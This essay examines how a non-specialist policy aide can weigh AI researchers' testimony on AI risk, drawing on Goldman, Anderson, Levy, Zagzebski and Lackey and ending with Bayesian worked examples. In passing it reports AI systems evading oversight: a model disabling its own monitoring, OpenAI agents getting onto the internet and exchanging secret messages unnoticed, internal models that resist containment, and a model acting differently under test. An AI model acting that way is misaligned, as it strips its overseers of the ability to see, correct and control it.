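# Relying on AI Researchers about Risk and Forming One's Own Views on AI Policy

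## What it means to defer, and which parts of an AI policy question are technical

Most people who vote, legislate or campaign on artificial intelligence (AI) are non-specialists, in the sense that they cannot check the technical work behind claims about its dangers. For example, an aide to a member of the United States Congress might have a history degree and six years' experience of farm policy when her boss asks for advice on a bill to halt the training of the most powerful AI models. (Training is the long computation by which a developer turns data into a working model.) She can read the bill, telephone experts and follow an argument, but she cannot rerun an experiment on a model or reliably tell a sound technical paper from a flawed one.

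A bill of roughly this kind exists. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and it would ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines that word as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but Sanders plans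 to bring it back in January, when Democrats will hold both chambers.

The aide has to decide when she can reasonably rely on AI researchers about risk, and how far to rely on them when they disagree. She also has to decide whether she can responsibly argue for a particular law or ban if her beliefs about risk rest on other people's judgement.

### Deference and its variants

To defer is to adopt a view, or move towards it, because someone else holds it and not because one has assessed the reasons for it. Suppose a researcher believes that next year's models will be able to break into hospital networks. An aide defers if she comes to believe this because she trusts the researcher. If the researcher takes her through the test results and they convince her, she has learned from the researcher without deferring.

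A person can defer partially, by shifting only a little towards an expert's view. *Epistemic deference*, a short online note, distinguishes deference from modesty, the habit of averaging the views of the people around you. Someone can defer to a single adviser and ignore everybody else, which can be rather immodest.

Any decision to defer involves two kinds of reasons. First-order reasons are evidence and arguments about the question itself. For example, a log showing that a model switched off its own monitoring software is a first-order reason to think such models are dangerous. Second-order reasons are evidence about how reliable the people answering the question are. If a researcher's last five predictions about AI came true, that is a second-order reason to believe the sixth. Philosophers usually use the somewhat wider term "higher-order evidence", which also covers evidence about one's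 own reliability. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, illustrate the difference with the weather. Black clouds are direct evidence against a belief that the day will be sunny. Discovering that one's past forecasts have regularly been too optimistic counts against the same belief indirectly, though it contains no information about today's sky.

Philosophers disagree about how the two sorts combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out the standard example. A pilot works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her evidence supports that conclusion very strongly. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think that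 she should become less confident. Others reply that the state of her brain has nothing to do with the amount of fuel in the tank. The aide's position is less paradoxical. The pilot has good first-order evidence and must decide whether to distrust her handling of it, whereas the aide has little such evidence and relies mostly on second-order reasons from the start.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) that policies can be democratically legitimate even if citizens cannot judge the science behind them, provided that citizens can make reliable second-order assessments of what trustworthy experts agree on. This condition is important for AI because researchers disagree about the size of the risk. Legislation already relies on expert testimony. The first finding in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial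 Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill to stop new data centre construction, is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. Readers learn from this who is worried, but to decide how much weight to give the warnings, they also need to know how reliable those people are on the subject.

Two more terms help distinguish what a person's own thinking has contributed to a view. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief that someone forms without deferring to others. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing good efficiently, many of whose members work on AI risk.) An independent impression may draw on other people's arguments, but not on the bare fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view takes that fact into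 account as well. Suppose the aide reads for a month and, going by the arguments alone, forms the independent impression that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 3 per cent. She then learns that several researchers with good records put it near 15 per cent, and she settles on 10 per cent as her all-things-considered view.

The 10 is normally the number to use for a decision, but it can mislead in conversation. If the aide reports it to her boss without explanation, and the boss treats it as one more opinion alongside the researchers' 15, the boss has counted the researchers' opinion twice. When enough people do this, the result is an information cascade, in which many people's stated opinions rest on the evidence of a few.

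### Believing and obeying

In everyday speech, "deferring" also covers doing as one is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something (such as a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act (such as a speed limit). A driver who thinks 55 miles an hour is absurdly slow still has to keep to it, but nobody requires her to change her mind about it. Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) reports a related point, that believing an authority requires trusting it for the truth, whereas one can obey an authority without trusting it to command the right action.

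Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a board of AI experts would give the new department independent scientific and technical advice, but the department would make the rules. It could consider the board's advice and reach a different conclusion. A company would have to follow a rule even if its engineers thought it misguided.

One person sometimes holds both roles. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because she knows more than others about fires and rescue. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring political authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority over the rest: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine,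 he applied the point to the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because they know best. Reasonable citizens could doubt that they do, and Estlund thinks this possibility is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the economists' rule.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter partly disagrees. She holds that expertise can be a basis for legitimate political authority, but adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists. Whether to halt AI training looks like such an issue. On either view, the aide commits no fallacy by believing a researcher about what a model can do. She would commit one by assuming that this knowledge gives the researcher a right to settle the law.

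### The premises of a halt

"Governments should halt the training of the most powerful AI models" is a policy claim, meaning a claim about what a government, company or public should do. A risk claim is about what AI systems may do and how likely that is. Advocates move quickly from risk claims to policy claims. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders says that the heads of the major AI companies publicly acknowledge that the technology is escaping their control. In the next sentence he concludes that letting them continue to make it more advanced is irresponsible. The conclusion may be right, but it needs more support than that acknowledgement provides.

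| Premise | Training that bears on it |
|---|---|
| What present systems can do | Machine learning; also computer security and biology |
| What later systems will do | Machine learning and forecasting |
| Whether developers can make them safe | Machine learning, especially AI safety research |
| Whether governments could enforce a halt | Law and diplomacy, with some computer engineering |
| What a halt would cost | Economics, and knowledge of the fields that use AI |
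| How to weigh the losses against the gains | No training settles this |

Jäger stresses that authority is relative to a domain, so a virologist is an authority on viruses but a layperson about plumbing. The same person can be an expert on one row of the table but not the next.

The premise about present capabilities is the easiest to check, at least for someone with the right skills and access. Sanders's office says that in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found their own way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Engineers with the logs can establish what the agents did, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether it amounts to "losing control", which is a matter of interpretation. The bill's definition also combines technical questions with questions of judgment.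 Deciding whether an existing model already "matches human performance across a broad range of tasks" requires technical test results, but it also requires lawyers and legislators to choose which humans and which tasks count.

There is less evidence about future systems, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Machine learning researchers can describe the trends and have some idea of what drives them. But predicting what models will do in five years takes forecasting skill, which someone good at building models may lack.

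The bill's two main provisions rest on different assumptions about safety. The pause ends once a regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models, which implies that developers can make advanced AI acceptably safe, given time and supervision. The permanent ban on superintelligence implies that they can't make it acceptably safe, or that nobody should take the chance. If an aide finds good technical support for only one of these assumptions, she should be willing to support only the provision that depends on it.

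Enforcement is almost entirely a question outside machine learning. Prison terms could deter an American company but not a foreign one, so the bill directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favours trying to slow down on similar terms. These statements are good evidence of what Hassabis and Amodei would accept, but very weak evidence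 about whether China would agree to stop or keep its word, and a career in AI gives no special insight into that.

Part of enforcement is technical, though, because inspectors need a way to tell what a data centre is computing. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), a survey of public-sector policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, found significant gaps between what governments want to do about AI and the technical tools available to do it.

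The losses from a halt depend on its length, and the Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed length. It would last until Congress's new department is running, so predicting its length requires knowledge of bureaucracy as much as of AI. Economists can estimate the output a country would lose during the pause, but medical researchers know better than economists which treatments might be delayed. Casar has tried to address that concern by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Roll Call quotes President Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and on that view a pause at home would give China the advantage.

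People who agreed on all of this would still have to weigh the possible harms against what it would take to prevent them. In a Senate speech in December 2026, Sanders conceded that the fears of leading experts might be misplaced, and went on, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a judgement about how much to give up for protection against a harm that may never come. Deciding how probable a disaster must be to justify a burdensome law is the same kind of judgement. Economists and moral philosophers can show what such a judgement implies and whether it fits with a person's other commitments, but they cannot show that a citizen who weighs things differently has made a technical error.

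People who share a fear can therefore disagree about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, asking for "a more measured approach". To understand why, the aide could look for Steinhauser's crux, the claim that would change his conclusion if he changed his mind about it. It might well be about enforcement or cost, in which case more evidence about dangerous models would not change his position.

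### Kinds of researcher

News reports tend to use "AI experts" for several different groups. AI researchers do any kind of technical research on AI, such as making models faster, cheaper or better at reading X-rays, and their work may not involve catastrophic risk. AI safety researchers are AI researchers who study how to prevent harm from advanced systems. They know the arguments and experiments on that subject best, though many chose the field because they were already worried. AI governance researchers study the laws, institutions and agreements that societies might use to control AI, and often come from law, economics or political science. The aide needs governance researchers most for the premises about enforcement and cost, where the other two groups have no particular training.

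The bill's supporters show why the label matters. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two employees of AI companies who endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome on the present path. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.) Scholz made the much stronger claim but has the job title less related to safety. The claim may still be right, since an engineer may have studied the question closely, but the aide would need to find out whether Scholz has. Even if both convinced her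 of the danger, she would still have to ask someone else whether a ban could work.

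## Philosophical arguments about when to trust an expert

The aide's problem is older than AI. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone who relies on an expert can be more rational than someone who insists on working everything out for herself. The expert has more evidence and handles it better, so a non-specialist who overrules the expert usually replaces good reasons with poor ones. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey quotes Hardwig's conclusion that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

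Hardwig also held that this kind of trust is blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. If he is right, the aide has no grounds for choosing between a researcher who tells her that advanced AI will probably kill everyone and another who tells her that this is science fiction.

### Goldman's two experts

Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that the trust need not be blind. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a non-specialist who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking the expert's are good. Goldman posed the problem for a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert before deciding.

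When to trust an expert depends a lot on what the novice can check. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can tell too. For the aide, "This model behaves differently when it detects a test" is esoteric, while "The company published no safety report on this model" is exoteric, because she can look for the report. A claim can also change from one to the other. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only someone with astronomical knowledge could tell whether it was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

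Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five sources of evidence about which expert to believe: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman does not think these will always settle the matter, and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

The aide usually cannot assess an expert's argument directly, because only specialists can check many of its premises. She can still watch how experts answer each other. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other does not, this is some sign that the first knows more, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Suppose a sceptic tells a congressional hearing that AI models only repeat their training data, and a safety researcher answers with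 a theorem that a model was the first to prove. The aide may not understand the theorem, but she can notice whether the sceptic addresses the example or just repeats the original claim. This works less well for claims about future systems, because nobody can test them yet and a clever speaker on either side can find an answer to almost any objection.

Agreement from other experts adds weight only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently, but AI researchers read many of the same papers and talk to one another.

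Third-party appraisal includes prizes, jobs and degrees. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement by those who award it that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. In machine learning, the methods are mostly for building and testing models. A doctorate in the field is therefore good evidence that a researcher can explain what a current model does, but much weaker evidence that she can foresee what superintelligence would do to a society. Credentials can also mislead about a whole profession. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

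It is unclear whether anyone is an expert on the largest AI risks. Grundmann argues in *Experts* that an expert must be competent in absolute terms, as well as more competent than most people. The phrenologist Franz Gall was not an expert on personality, however much he knew about skulls, because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. AI researchers surely know more than the public about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they may not know enough for anyone to take their estimates at face value.

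Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence. If somebody is repeatedly right about things that novices could not check at the time, she probably has a way of knowing that other people lack. This is especially convincing when the right answer is hard to guess, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands. People with proven records can then vouch for others, including those they have trained.

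AI claims vary in how soon a non-expert can check them. If a researcher says that models will be able to run a small online business by next summer, the aide can check next summer. If the researcher says that a superintelligent system would resist being shut down, nobody can check until such a system exists, which may be too late for the answer to be useful. The aide can test researchers only on their short-range claims, and she has to guess how far skill at those carries over to the rest.

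### Pay, recruitment and unreleased models

Goldman's remaining source of evidence, the experts' interests and biases, is often the easiest for an outsider to investigate. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, since the companies may have paid mainly for studies they expected to go well, and sincere people can also drift towards the conclusion that suits them. If one expert has a clear bias and the other does not, and the novice has no other evidence, Goldman says she should put more trust in the unbiased one.

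Many AI researchers have a large financial stake in the companies they work for. An employee with $2 million in company shares would lose $1 million if a strict law halved their value, so she has an incentive to conclude that the risks are manageable. By the same logic, an employee who warns that her company's models are dangerous is speaking against her own interest, so her warning deserves some extra weight.

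Critics reply that such a warning is also an advertisement, because a product that might overthrow humanity sounds powerful. Strict rules might also hurt a large company less than its smaller rivals. The aide can't easily tell which effect is bigger, but she can look at what the speaker is asking for. It is harder to accuse someone of marketing if they want Congress to halt their own employer's training runs than if they describe a terrible danger and ask for nothing that would cost the company money.

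Researchers outside the companies have interests too. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Goldman notes that a whole research community competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of its findings to outsiders, and that this is harder for a novice to spot than one person's shareholding. An academic who has said for ten years that the danger is imaginary also has a reputation to protect.

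Recruitment can produce a bias even when no money is involved. Suppose 1,000 students could go into AI safety research. A hundred of them already think catastrophe is likely, and half of those join the field. Of the other 900, one in fifty joins. The field then has 50 worried recruits and 18 unworried ones, so nearly three-quarters of its members thought catastrophe was likely before they did any research. If a survey later finds that three-quarters of AI safety researchers are very worried, the aide may learn from it only what kind of people chose to join the field.

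The reverse happens at companies that build AI, since people who think the work might end the world have a reason to stay away. Neither effect shows that the people it selects are wrong. People who choose to monitor volcanoes presumably thought volcanoes were dangerous before they started, and they were right. But the aide should give more weight to researchers who changed their minds in either direction after looking closely than to those whose research confirmed what they already believed.

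Secrecy is a further difficulty, which Goldman's paper does not discuss. In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop.

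Goldman's novice cannot check esoteric claims because she lacks training, whereas the aide's obstacle is lack of access, which affects other experts too. A professor of machine learning who has never used these models is in almost the same position as the aide. The people with the best evidence also hold the most company shares, so an aide who followed the usual advice to prefer disinterested experts would favor people who have not seen the tests.

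The Axios report still gives her some evidence. Employees who doubt that their employer can safely sell its best product seem to be speaking against their own interest. They also disagree about the remedy, which makes it less likely that they are all repeating a company line. But she does not know how severe the failures were, or how many of the worried employees saw them firsthand. A credible outsider with access to the models could answer both questions, so asking for such access would probably help her more than another interview with an insider.

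### Anderson's criteria and the climate example

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she looks for criteria that anyone with a high school education and web access could apply. They concern expertise, honesty, consensus, and what she calls epistemic responsibility.

She ranks expertise in seven levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and those with doctorates in the field itself. Above them are scientists who regularly publish in the field, then those whose findings other specialists build on, and finally the field's leaders. A person's word carries more weight at each level, and the increase is steepest over the top three.

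Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other researchers. People fail to do this if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this reply doesn't address the evidence.

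The last step is to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys of specialists and statements by bodies such as national academies of science. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

She thought all this was easy in the case of climate change because she had tried it, starting from a Google search for "global warming" and following links from Wikipedia. One review had found that 75 per cent of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey, 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory. An opposing petition claimed 31,072 signatures. *Scientific American* sampled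 30 of the signatories who claimed a relevant doctorate and found one active researcher among them.

But many Americans did not use the criteria, or used them badly. Anderson cites polls in which the share who believed that humans had caused global warming fell from 61 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2010. She blames misleading news reports, the tendency of like-minded people to live and talk together, and the habit of judging experts by whether one likes their message. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, participants judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the authors described global warming as a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values said they were, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and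 86 per cent. An aide who already dislikes technology companies should expect to overrate their critics' expertise.

AI risk is a much harder case than climate change. Anderson's ladder can't settle whom to trust when the people at the top disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that led to modern AI. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might cause human extinction, while LeCun dismissed the idea. The test of responsibility works badly too. Applied strictly, it would rule out most of the people worth hearing, because researchers of every opinion publish important results on company websites and speak to journalists before any journal has reviewed the work.

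That leaves Anderson's advice to suspend judgement. The aide can follow it by declining to say which camp is right. But her boss still has to decide whether to support the ban, and suspending judgement about a danger is different from treating its probability as zero.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's fail where people most need them. He accepts that the criteria are sensible and that people use them, but says that applying them properly in a long-running dispute takes expertise that the novice lacks.

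Scientists rightly depend on one another all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors typically cannot repeat each other's part of the work. The healthy amount of dependence varies by subfield. So when climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of "groupthink", an outsider has no good way to tell whether the scientists are copying one another too much or just doing normal science.

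Levy makes similar points about the other criteria. Lasting disputes have people with impressive credentials on both sides, and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign against climate science. Each side can accuse the other of bias, because mainstream scientists also want grants and prestige. Experts can disagree even about past results. Economists and epidemiologists still argue about whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm, and researchers have not settled whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths.

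Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field judges a question in another. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses usually lacks the competence to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Levy argues that a novice who decides between rival experts does much the same thing, and is at least as unreliable.

Levy argues that in practice people extend the trust they already have. A reader of the *New York Times* trusts the paper, and so trusts the climate scientist it quotes. A Fox News viewer does the same with a climate sceptic. Both respond reasonably to the cues they get, but the Fox viewer started by trusting the wrong source. Levy writes, "If we don't already trust well, the criteria won't help us trust better."

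Levy mentions AI once, when discussing track records. He says he has little hope of understanding how a large language model works, but can easily see the difference between ChatGPT working and ChatGPT producing nonsense. He notes that such checks have limits. For example, new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Much AI safety work has this problem. If a company adds a safeguard and no disaster follows, the aide cannot tell whether the safeguard prevented one.

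Some evidence suggests that non-specialists are better at part of this task than one might expect from Levy's argument. WAMC's *We May Not Need an Electorate of Scientists* (2016) describes a study in which students rated how relevant different kinds of expert were to several scientific texts. Most of the students said they knew very little about the topics, but their ratings correlated strongly with the researchers' benchmark, which was built from scientific papers and journals. So the aide can probably tell that a question about enforcing a treaty calls for a specialist in arms control, not a machine learning engineer. But the students did not have to choose between two relevant experts who disagreed, which is the task Levy thinks is hopeless.

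His argument is also weaker for new disputes than for old ones. He reasons that if a criterion could have settled a lasting dispute, people would already have used it to do so. That is plausible for evolution, which people have argued about since the nineteenth century. The dispute about advanced AI is much younger, and as new models come out, anyone can check some predictions that used to be esoteric. An aide who writes down what each researcher expects of next year's models may, in a year, have useful evidence that nobody has now.

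More importantly, if well-informed and apparently honest researchers disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, the aide can take their disagreement as a sign that the question is difficult and settle on a probability between theirs, rather than choosing one side. Levy could fairly reply that deciding how much weight to give each researcher also takes expertise, but a mistake in the weights will usually do less damage than fully accepting the wrong side's estimate.

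If Levy is right, the aide should not expect careful checking to show her which researchers are correct about AI risk. She can still use the criteria to decide whom to consult and to discount the worst testimony, and Levy says that reminders to check an expert's credentials or funding are sometimes helpful. But he mainly hopes for better institutions. Trade associations and stock exchanges developed to vouch for strangers when buyers and sellers stopped knowing one another personally, and he thinks societies urgently need something similar for knowledge. For AI, an obvious candidate would be a body of inspectors with access to unreleased models, provided that both worried and unworried researchers accepted its findings.

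### Does an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Even if the aide finds a researcher she has good reason to trust, she still needs to know how to combine the researcher's opinion with her own.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons rather than being added to them. She takes this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the cost of a ticket. She still has those other reasons, but she sets them aside. Zagzebski thinks a person can do this and remain independent, because someone who governs her own beliefs conscientiously will notice that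 some people are more likely than she is to get at the truth, and will judge for herself that she should believe them.

The main argument for this view is that deferring makes the aide more accurate. Suppose that a researcher answers yes-or-no questions about AI models correctly 90 per cent of the time and the aide 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the aide always adopts the researcher's answer, she will also be right 90 per cent of the time. The two disagree on 42 questions in every 100, and the researcher is right on 36 of those. If the aide keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, her accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

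Zagzebski also cites evidence from psychology. When a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, people asked to predict the next flash tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right on about 62 per cent of flashes. Rats choose green every time and are right on 75 per cent.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren partly defends Zagzebski. He argues that if we tell someone she ought to believe a scientist on authority, we can't also criticise her for failing to weigh all the evidence herself. He finds the same pattern in ordinary trust, since parents who install cameras to watch the babysitter do not really trust her. But he adds that an expert can only pass on good reasons that she already has. A legislature can create a duty to drive on the left by passing a law, but a researcher cannot make a catastrophe more likely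 by announcing one. If her grounds for the claim are poor, everyone who believes it on her word has poor grounds too.

Lackey rejects Zagzebski's view and thinks an expert's word is always one piece of evidence, which people should weigh with everything else they know. One of her objections is that people who grow up in a cult or a white supremacist group may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth. On Zagzebski's view it would then be rational for them to believe whatever the leaders say.

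Zagzebski answers worries about absurd claims by arguing that an outrageous statement can destroy a person's authority. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour will stop treating the doctor as an authority on her health. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by weighing it against other things she knows, which Zagzebski says the patient should not do.

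Lackey also thinks the argument from accuracy proves less than it seems to. The aide could match the researcher's 90 per cent without setting her own reasons aside, by giving the researcher's opinion enough weight to outweigh them every time. She could do better still by following the researcher except when she knows the researcher is wrong. For example, if the researcher tells her that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause every AI system in the country, and she can see from the text that it wouldn't, she should go by the text.

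Lackey thinks of experts as advisers. Members of a jury, for example, hear expert witnesses from both sides, weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence, and reach their own verdict. A good adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a reliable colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, and the oncologist may know that it is, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it as an expert because she has not seen the test results and cannot explain them.

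Lackey considers an objection from Hardwig that a complete novice has nothing to weigh. For example, someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may be unable to assess the answer. Lackey replies that this person can still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that the scientist's word may be strong enough evidence to practically settle the question.

Lackey's view has a weakness that matters for AI. She says that even a person who cannot tell which expert is right can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens well and is open-minded. That may be true, but a charming and patient adviser can be wrong, and Goldman's warning about polished debaters applies here too. Weighing can also let in the aide's own prejudices. Lackey admits that someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism might do better to defer to a perceptive colleague than to combine the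 colleague's judgement with her own. An aide whose boss badly wants a ban might have similar doubts about her own judgement of the danger.

*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues against a general policy of replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment, even for limited kinds of cases. That seems right for AI, where the quality of expert knowledge varies widely between questions. On some questions, though, the choice between the two views hardly matters. If engineers with access to the logs say that OpenAI's agents sent one another secret messages in July, the aide has no competing evidence and should believe them, as Zagzebski and Lackey would both say for slightly different reasons.

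Zagzebski and Lackey would give the aide different advice about the probability of a catastrophe. Her own estimate was 3 per cent, and several researchers with good records put it near 15. If she judges that these researchers are more likely to be right than she is, Zagzebski's view implies that she should believe 15 and set her own estimate aside. On Lackey's view, she should still give her own estimate some weight. She might settle on 10, or on 14 if she decides that a month's reading deserves very little weight.

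When researchers with equally good records disagree, Zagzebski's view is much less helpful. If one says 1 per cent and another says 40, the aide cannot adopt both beliefs, and Lackey points out that choosing between them would mean weighing the evidence again. The aide could look for a higher authority, such as a panel whose collective judgement she trusts more than her own, but there is no panel that both camps accept as one. On Lackey's approach, she can at least ask both researchers to explain their reasons and respond to each other's, and ask each what they have seen for themselves and what they are taking from colleagues.

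Keeping notes on a researcher's arguments takes longer than adopting the researcher's risk estimate, but it also protects a reader who has trusted the wrong person. Suppose she learns next year that her favourite researcher hid a large shareholding. If she had only adopted the researcher's beliefs, she would have to start again, but with notes she can check which arguments depended on the researcher's word.

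## Probability models of how far expert opinion should move a non-specialist

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, lets the aide calculate how much one researcher's claim should change her view. Neither Zagzebski nor Lackey gives her a way to do this. To use the rule, she has to estimate how likely the researcher would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

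### One expert and five experts

Suppose the aide wonders whether next year's AI models will be able to escape their developers' control. Before asking anyone, she puts the chance at 10 per cent. In odds, that is 1 to 9: one chance that they will, against nine that they won't. An engineer then tells her that they will. The aide guesses that this engineer would say so 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Dividing 60 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 3, and the rule is a simple multiplication:

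odds after the testimony = odds before the testimony × likelihood ratio

So 1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

An engineer who would predict an escape 90 per cent of the time regardless of the facts has a ratio of 1, and the aide should stay at 10 per cent after hearing him, however sincere he is. A denial can also change the aide's estimate. The engineer with a ratio of 3 would say "no" 40 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, so a "no" from her halves the odds and lowers the aide's estimate to about 5 per cent.

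Each further engineer of the same quality who says yes multiplies the odds by 3, as long as the engineers are independent. Two yeses in total bring the aide to 50 per cent, three to 75, and five to about 96 (odds of 27 to 1). If three engineers say yes and two say no, she should put the chance of an escape at 43 per cent, even though most of the engineers predict one.

Independent engineers will often agree because they are all responding to the same facts. Independence only rules out agreement for other reasons, such as copying. Suppose all five engineers took their view from one colleague's blog post, and would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong. If the colleague's word has a ratio of 3, the aide should raise her probability only to 25 per cent, rather than the 96 per cent she would reach if the five had formed their opinions independently.

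### Worry among people who chose to study a danger

Testimony is weaker evidence when people who are already worried are the most likely to join a field, as in the previous section's example, even if nobody copies anyone else's opinion. Suppose 95 per cent of safety researchers would be worried about an escape if the risk were high, and 80 per cent would be worried if it were low. One safety researcher's worry then has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, which raises the aide's probability that the risk is high from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.

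| Number who agree | Independent, ratio of 3 each | All repeating one source | Worried safety researchers, ratio of 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% | 21% |

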